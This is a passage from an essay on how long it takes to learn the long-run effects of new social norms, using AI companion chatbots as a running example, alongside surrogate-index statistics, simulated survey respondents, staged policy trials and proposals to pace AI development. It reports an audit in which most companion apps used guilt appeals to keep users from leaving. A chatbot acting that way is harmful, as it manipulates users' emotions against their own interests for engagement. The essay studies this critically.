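If this finding holds up, it undermines the most obvious measure of success, which is whether users return. A company may count returning users as satisfied, much as Mill judged pleasures by what experienced people prefer. But people can want more of something they enjoy less, so their return is weak evidence that it is good for them. Companies may also encourage the habit. The review describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. The audit found that these messages kept people talking longer. But the review also cites research on students suggesting that companions may be a lifeline for some in acute distress.

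The year-long study comes closer to a norm's timescale. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and that people who used them this way more often tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first result held. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, all the data were self-reported, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. The findings justify more research but are far from conclusive.

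Surveys taken at a single moment do not settle the matter either. Stanford researchers analysed the conversations of over 1,000 Character.AI users, and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that users with few friends who turned to companions had poorer well-being. In Stanford HAI's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users, Stanford study finds*, one of the researchers compares companions to a "social snack" that eases loneliness without nourishing anyone. But Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that how much people used companions did not directly predict their loneliness. Personality, the size of a person's social network and problematic use mattered more. An average effect near zero would be compatible with companions helping some people and harming others, as it was with social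 media.

The trials were short compared with the time the most important results take to appear. Four weeks is 0.3 per cent of 25 years, and Folk and Dunn's year is 4 per cent. Longer studies would still leave out some of those results. Like the trials of giving up social media, the companion trials tested one person's habit rather than a norm. If most of a user's friends also had companions, they might ring her less often, or they might lean on her less and be better company. The adults in these studies also remember friendship before chatbots. A child who first learns to confide in someone by talking to a machine will not, and we cannot learn from studies of adults what her friendships will be like at 40. By then she will probably have used many later companions, so even her own history will not show how the first one affected her.

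## Ways to get evidence sooner

To learn how children who confide in a chatbot at ten will get on with their friends at forty, researchers can wait thirty years, look for something measurable now that predicts the answer, or simulate the children on a computer. Governments could introduce the practice in a way that leaves some children without it for comparison, and AI companies could slow down. People have tried versions of all these approaches, mostly for other purposes, so we can say roughly how much time each one saves.

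### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is an early measurement that people use to predict a result they will only be able to see much later. Cancer researchers, for example, use the size of a tumour to predict survival. When several early measurements point in different directions, someone has to decide how much each one matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated in 2019, replace that judgement with a calculation based on two groups of people. In the first group, an experiment, researchers know who received a treatment and how it affected early outcomes, but the late result has not happened yet. In the second group they know both the early outcomes and the late result, and they do not need to know who received what. The calculation has three steps:

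1. In the second group, estimate how well the early outcomes predict the late result.
2. Use this estimate to predict the late result for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

The prediction in step 2 is the surrogate index. In the simplest version:

predicted long-run effect = (effect on proxy 1 × weight of proxy 1) + (effect on proxy 2 × weight of proxy 2) + …

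Suppose smaller classes raise children's maths scores by 3 points and their reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, among adults whose childhood scores are on record, each extra maths point is associated with $200 more in yearly pay and each extra reading point with $100 more. Researchers can then predict, while the children are still in school, that smaller classes will raise their yearly pay as adults by 3 × $200 + 2 × $100 = $800.

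The key assumption, which statisticians call surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late result only through the proxies. Among children with the same background and test scores, for example, class size should not help predict future pay. The assumption fails if small classes also make children more persistent in a way that tests do not measure. Using several proxies makes this kind of failure less likely. A second assumption, comparability, is that people with the same background and early outcomes have the same late results in both groups.

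Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californians on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. In Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict this result from Riverside's early data and the records of 13,725 people in three other counties.

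| Quarters of early data | Raw effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index prediction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After eighteen months, the raw effect was nearly twice the true one because the programme helped a great deal at first and less later. The index corrected for this by using the other counties' records of how early employment usually related to later employment. Its estimate from eighteen months of data was almost the same as the result from nine years.

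This is an impressive result, but the test was fairly easy. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already in the early data. The proxies and the long-term outcome also measured much the same thing, whether someone had a job. And the comparability assumption failed a direct check. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record, a small gap but too large to attribute to chance. Athey and colleagues could run that check only because they had the nine years of data that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

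They also calculated what the early data would show without the assumptions. With six quarters of proxies but no surrogacy assumption, the programme's effect could have been anything from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range ran from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. So most of the information about the long run came from the assumptions, even though the index was almost exactly right in this case.

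For a new way of life, comparability is the harder assumption to defend. With the custody norm from the earlier timetable, for example, researchers might find that in the past, children who often saw their fathers at age ten were more likely to look after them at fifty. But when most children lived with their mothers, fathers who saw their children often had usually made an effort to do so. Under the new norm, almost every father sees his child half the week, whether he is devoted or not. The proxy, frequent contact, is therefore a weaker sign of devotion, and the weight estimated from past data will probably be too high.

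The people who supply the weights also have to be old enough for their late results to be known:

latest birth year in the second group = current year − age at which the result appears

Today's evidence about friendships at forty comes from people born around 1986. They were about 21 when Apple released the first iPhone, and none of them confided in a chatbot as children. The more a norm changes childhood, the less we can learn about its effects from these people's lives. By contrast, doctors could predict a barman's risk of cancer from the cotinine in his blood because a ban on smoking in pubs did not change how lungs respond to smoke.

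A proxy can also stop predicting an outcome when companies optimize for the proxy itself. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. This works while the advertisements are informative, because people who click are interested in the product, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without producing any sales. Reported loneliness could become unreliable in the same way. In the past, a teenager who reported feeling less lonely had usually made friends, so the report predicted later friendships. A companion app designed to make her feel less lonely could improve her answers without giving her any friends.

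Technology firms use surrogate indices routinely. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of this practice, describes the short run as 7 days or the length of a typical experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions of revenue over 18 months with actual revenue and found no detectable difference once the first month's data were included. A firm can therefore discover a mistake in 18 months and correct the weights, whereas one such check for the custody norm takes about 45 years. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a shared library of proxies that have predicted long-term results in several studies. Such a library would help most with norms that closely resemble earlier ones.

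### Simulated people

Some researchers hope to replace part of the trial with language models, the software behind chatbots. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with its own memories. The characters started conversations, formed relationships and organised activities together. Park and colleagues suggested that simulations like this could one day "test and prototype social systems and theories". If that worked for norms, a society could simulate a generation growing up under a new norm in far less time than a real trial would take.

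*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested how well a language model could simulate real people. Researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The model read each person's interview and then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as if it were that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. The model's answers matched theirs 69.4 per cent of the time when it had only the interviews, and 72.8 per cent when it also had other survey answers.

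The study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a ratio:

normalised accuracy = how often the simulation matches the person ÷ how often the person matches herself two weeks later

By this measure, the revised figures are 87 and 92 per cent. An ordinary statistical method scored 72.6 per cent, about as well as the best simulation, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model didn't need those answers, so it could be useful for a norm so new that nobody has surveyed people about it.

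Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what a trial does. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it to predict 476 effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results (1 would be perfect), and it did no worse on studies that were unpublished when it was trained. But the experiments mostly measured how people answered questions shortly after reading something, so the model was predicting first reactions.

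Predictions about individuals are less reliable. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulated versions of them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated people varied less than the real ones. A simulation may therefore get the average right but miss a norm's harm to a minority, and that possible harm is what matters most in the dispute about social media.

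None of these tests covers results decades away. Park and colleagues checked answers over two weeks, and *Identity from the Outside* notes that their evidence does not follow people over time. The simulated town ran for two days, while a 25-year lag is about 9,000 days. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), characters of this kind lose coherence within hours of simulated time unless they can look up their memories and periodically reflect on them. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that characters in long simulations may behave more and more alike, and that they may repeat events the model has read about. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, so some of these faults may already be smaller.

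Even with better models, researchers can only check a simulated year against the real one, so they can't check a simulation of 2050 until then. They could partly test a model on past norms, for example by having it predict how the divorce laws of the 1970s affected children. But the training data of today's models probably includes the studies that answered this question, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the laws.

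The second problem is that people's values change as they live by a norm. A simulation based on an interview with the ambitious employee at thirty could accurately show that she dislikes the six o'clock rule. Simulating her at fifty would require knowing how twenty years of free evenings change people like her, which the trial was meant to show.

Simulation is therefore most useful before a trial. The staff could test twenty versions of the six o'clock rule on simulated colleagues, drop those that cause immediate confusion and try the best two or three for real. That would save months of failed attempts, but the long-term effects of the remaining versions would still take just as long to appear.

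### Imagining the results

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" in imagination of the different things a person might do. She follows each one to its likely outcome and notices how she responds to it. An imagined act can be taken back, so she can find out that a choice would be a mistake before she makes it.

An accurate rehearsal avoids the entire lag. Before the staff adopt the six o'clock rule, one of them might imagine a client with an emergency at eight in the evening, and they could add a rota at once. Rehearsal works here because everyone already knows what such an evening is like. It works less well for a life unlike any people have known, for the reasons L. A. Paul gave about having a first child and Fuerstein gave about segregation.

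The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a more disciplined kind of foresight to new technology. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), he accepts that predictions about technology have often been bad. For example, writers predicted that the internet would trap people in political echo chambers, but its real effects were much more complicated. He thinks the mistake was to infer a technology's social effects from the technology alone, ignoring the influence of people and institutions.

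Lazar proposes asking which features of a system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the society that will use it, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. He limits the question to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI systems and institutions. He thinks this work is most worthwhile when a technology is improving quickly, may reach the public soon after its invention, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be redesigned.

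AI companions fit this description. Companies earn more when users stay longer, and a chatbot can talk like a friend, so one could have predicted that some companies would make users feel guilty about leaving. The audit of companion apps later found that some did. A regulator could have banned the practice on the first day, without waiting to see how it affected users.

Lazar's own example is discriminatory algorithms. They have done less harm than readers of the research might have feared, and he credits the researchers who exposed the danger early and worked on remedies. This is plausible, but the harm would also have been modest if the researchers had overestimated the danger. When people act on a warning and little harm follows, it is hard to confirm that the warning was right unless some places ignored it.

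The method has a more basic limit for norms with a long lag. Lazar keeps the horizon manageable by holding society roughly fixed while he varies the technology. But a girl who is ten now will be forty in 2056, and we can't assume society will stay fixed for thirty years. A list of dangers and benefits also doesn't show how they balance out over a life. Lazar argues that even AI powerful enough to transform every part of society may lie within the horizon, since it will probably resemble today's systems and come from today's companies, though he allows that others reasonably disagree. Even if he is right, he is talking about what such AI could do when it arrives, and a norm's late results would come decades afterwards.

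### Keeping comparisons available

The people who try a new norm first take the risk, while everyone learns from them, so there will be too few useful trials unless someone arranges them. Governments can arrange them. The effects of a norm will take just as long to appear, but when they do, it will be clear what caused them, without another decade of argument.

One way is to try different versions in different places. GAIN did this to some extent. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into training. The counties had different populations, so comparing them directly would have mixed the effects of the programme with differences between the people in it. The trial therefore kept a control group in each county, which let researchers compare each version with no programme, and it followed everyone for nine years.

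Keeping a comparison group is harder for a norm than for a job programme. One child abstaining alone does not test a norm, so the group has to be a whole school or town that agrees to keep the old arrangement. Because neighbours resemble one another, a trial with ten towns on each side also gives much less information than one with thousands of separate people. It must also be fair to ask people to keep the old arrangement, so it would have been wrong to keep some estates under slavery for comparison.

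Staged adoption gives researchers a comparison group, even though everyone gets the change eventually. In 1998 Mexico began a trial of Progresa, which paid poor rural mothers whose children went to school and attended clinics. Officials chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start first, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Until then, researchers could use the late villages to estimate what would have happened without the payments, and they soon found that more children were staying in school in the early villages.

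Once the late villages joined, the only difference left was a year and a half of payments:

difference in exposure = years between the stages

A result that takes 25 years to appear will therefore come from comparing people with slightly more and slightly less exposure to the same change. That is better than no comparison, particularly when a few years matter a lot. A boy of fourteen who left school just before the payments reached his village may never have gone back, so a short gap between stages could still affect his pay at forty. But staged adoption can show the result before the last region adopts the change only if that region waits longer than the result takes to appear, and no government is likely to make a region wait 25 years.

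A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so a norm that turns out badly does not survive just because nobody repeals it. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder until 31 July 1970, when the death penalty would return unless both Houses voted otherwise. They voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. The opposition had complained that the government was asking for a decision before the full murder figures for 1969 were available. Many members would have voted the same way whatever the figures showed, because they thought execution was wrong in itself.

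Five years was long enough to see whether murders rose sharply, but a sunset clause can also expire too early. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, but owners could keep those they already had. Christopher Koper and colleagues, who evaluated the law for the Justice Department, reported in 2004 that it was still too soon to judge its effect on gun crime because so many older magazines remained in circulation. Congress let the ban lapse that September. Ten years was too short to outlast the delay caused by old habits and possessions, one of the four causes of lag.

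A sunset clause is useful only if it expires after the main results appear. By the earlier estimate for the custody norm, a result that appears at age thirty takes 35 years. Under a five-year clause, legislators would have to judge the norm by school marks and quarrels at handovers, but a 35-year clause would hardly restrain them. Repeated reviews, each with a list of the results that should be visible by then, would be a reasonable compromise. Sunset clauses apply only to laws, though, so they cannot end informal norms such as the expectation that a twelve-year-old has a phone.

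### Slowing down

If learning can't go much faster, change could go more slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, proposed this for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and said that recent failures of control had alarmed him. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement between governments worldwide. He thought that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to make the systems much safer.

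His main aim is to keep AI under control, and a year or two may be very valuable for that because researchers can experiment on a model in days. He also says that more time would let the public deliberate about how society should use AI. But one or two years is only 4 to 8 per cent of a 25-year lag in learning from norms.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of delay. If a company releases a product two years later, people adopt it and see its results two years later, so the time between adoption and results is unchanged. Delay helps only if people use it to prepare, or if the practice then spreads more slowly. Suppose a two-year delay instead stretched the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in a decade over twelve years. A 25-year lag would then span 113 years' worth of change at the old rate (100 in the first twelve years and 13 in the remaining thirteen), compared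 with 115 without the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace of progress. These measures would govern how companies build AI, but people could still adopt the chatbots already on sale as fast as they liked, which is how a norm about confiding in them would spread.

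The delays so far have been much shorter than a year. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

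The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes, as an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models stand between self-improving AI and the most dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most:

6 × 14 = 84 days

At 60 to 90 days each, the total would be 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of Amodei's year or two. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Slowing down would also delay cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a general delay would put other families in that position.

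A delay of a year or two could still help people learn about norms if they planned for it. It is long enough to see results like those of smoking bans and traffic charges. About the same time, six quarters, was enough for the surrogate index in Riverside, but researchers would first need to find suitable proxies, which takes decades of records that a short delay can't provide. The most useful step would be to measure how children live now, since later researchers lacked such a baseline for the first kibbutz children and for New Lanark. While many ten-year-olds still have no AI companion, researchers could record how many friends children that age have, whom they confide in and how they spend their evenings.
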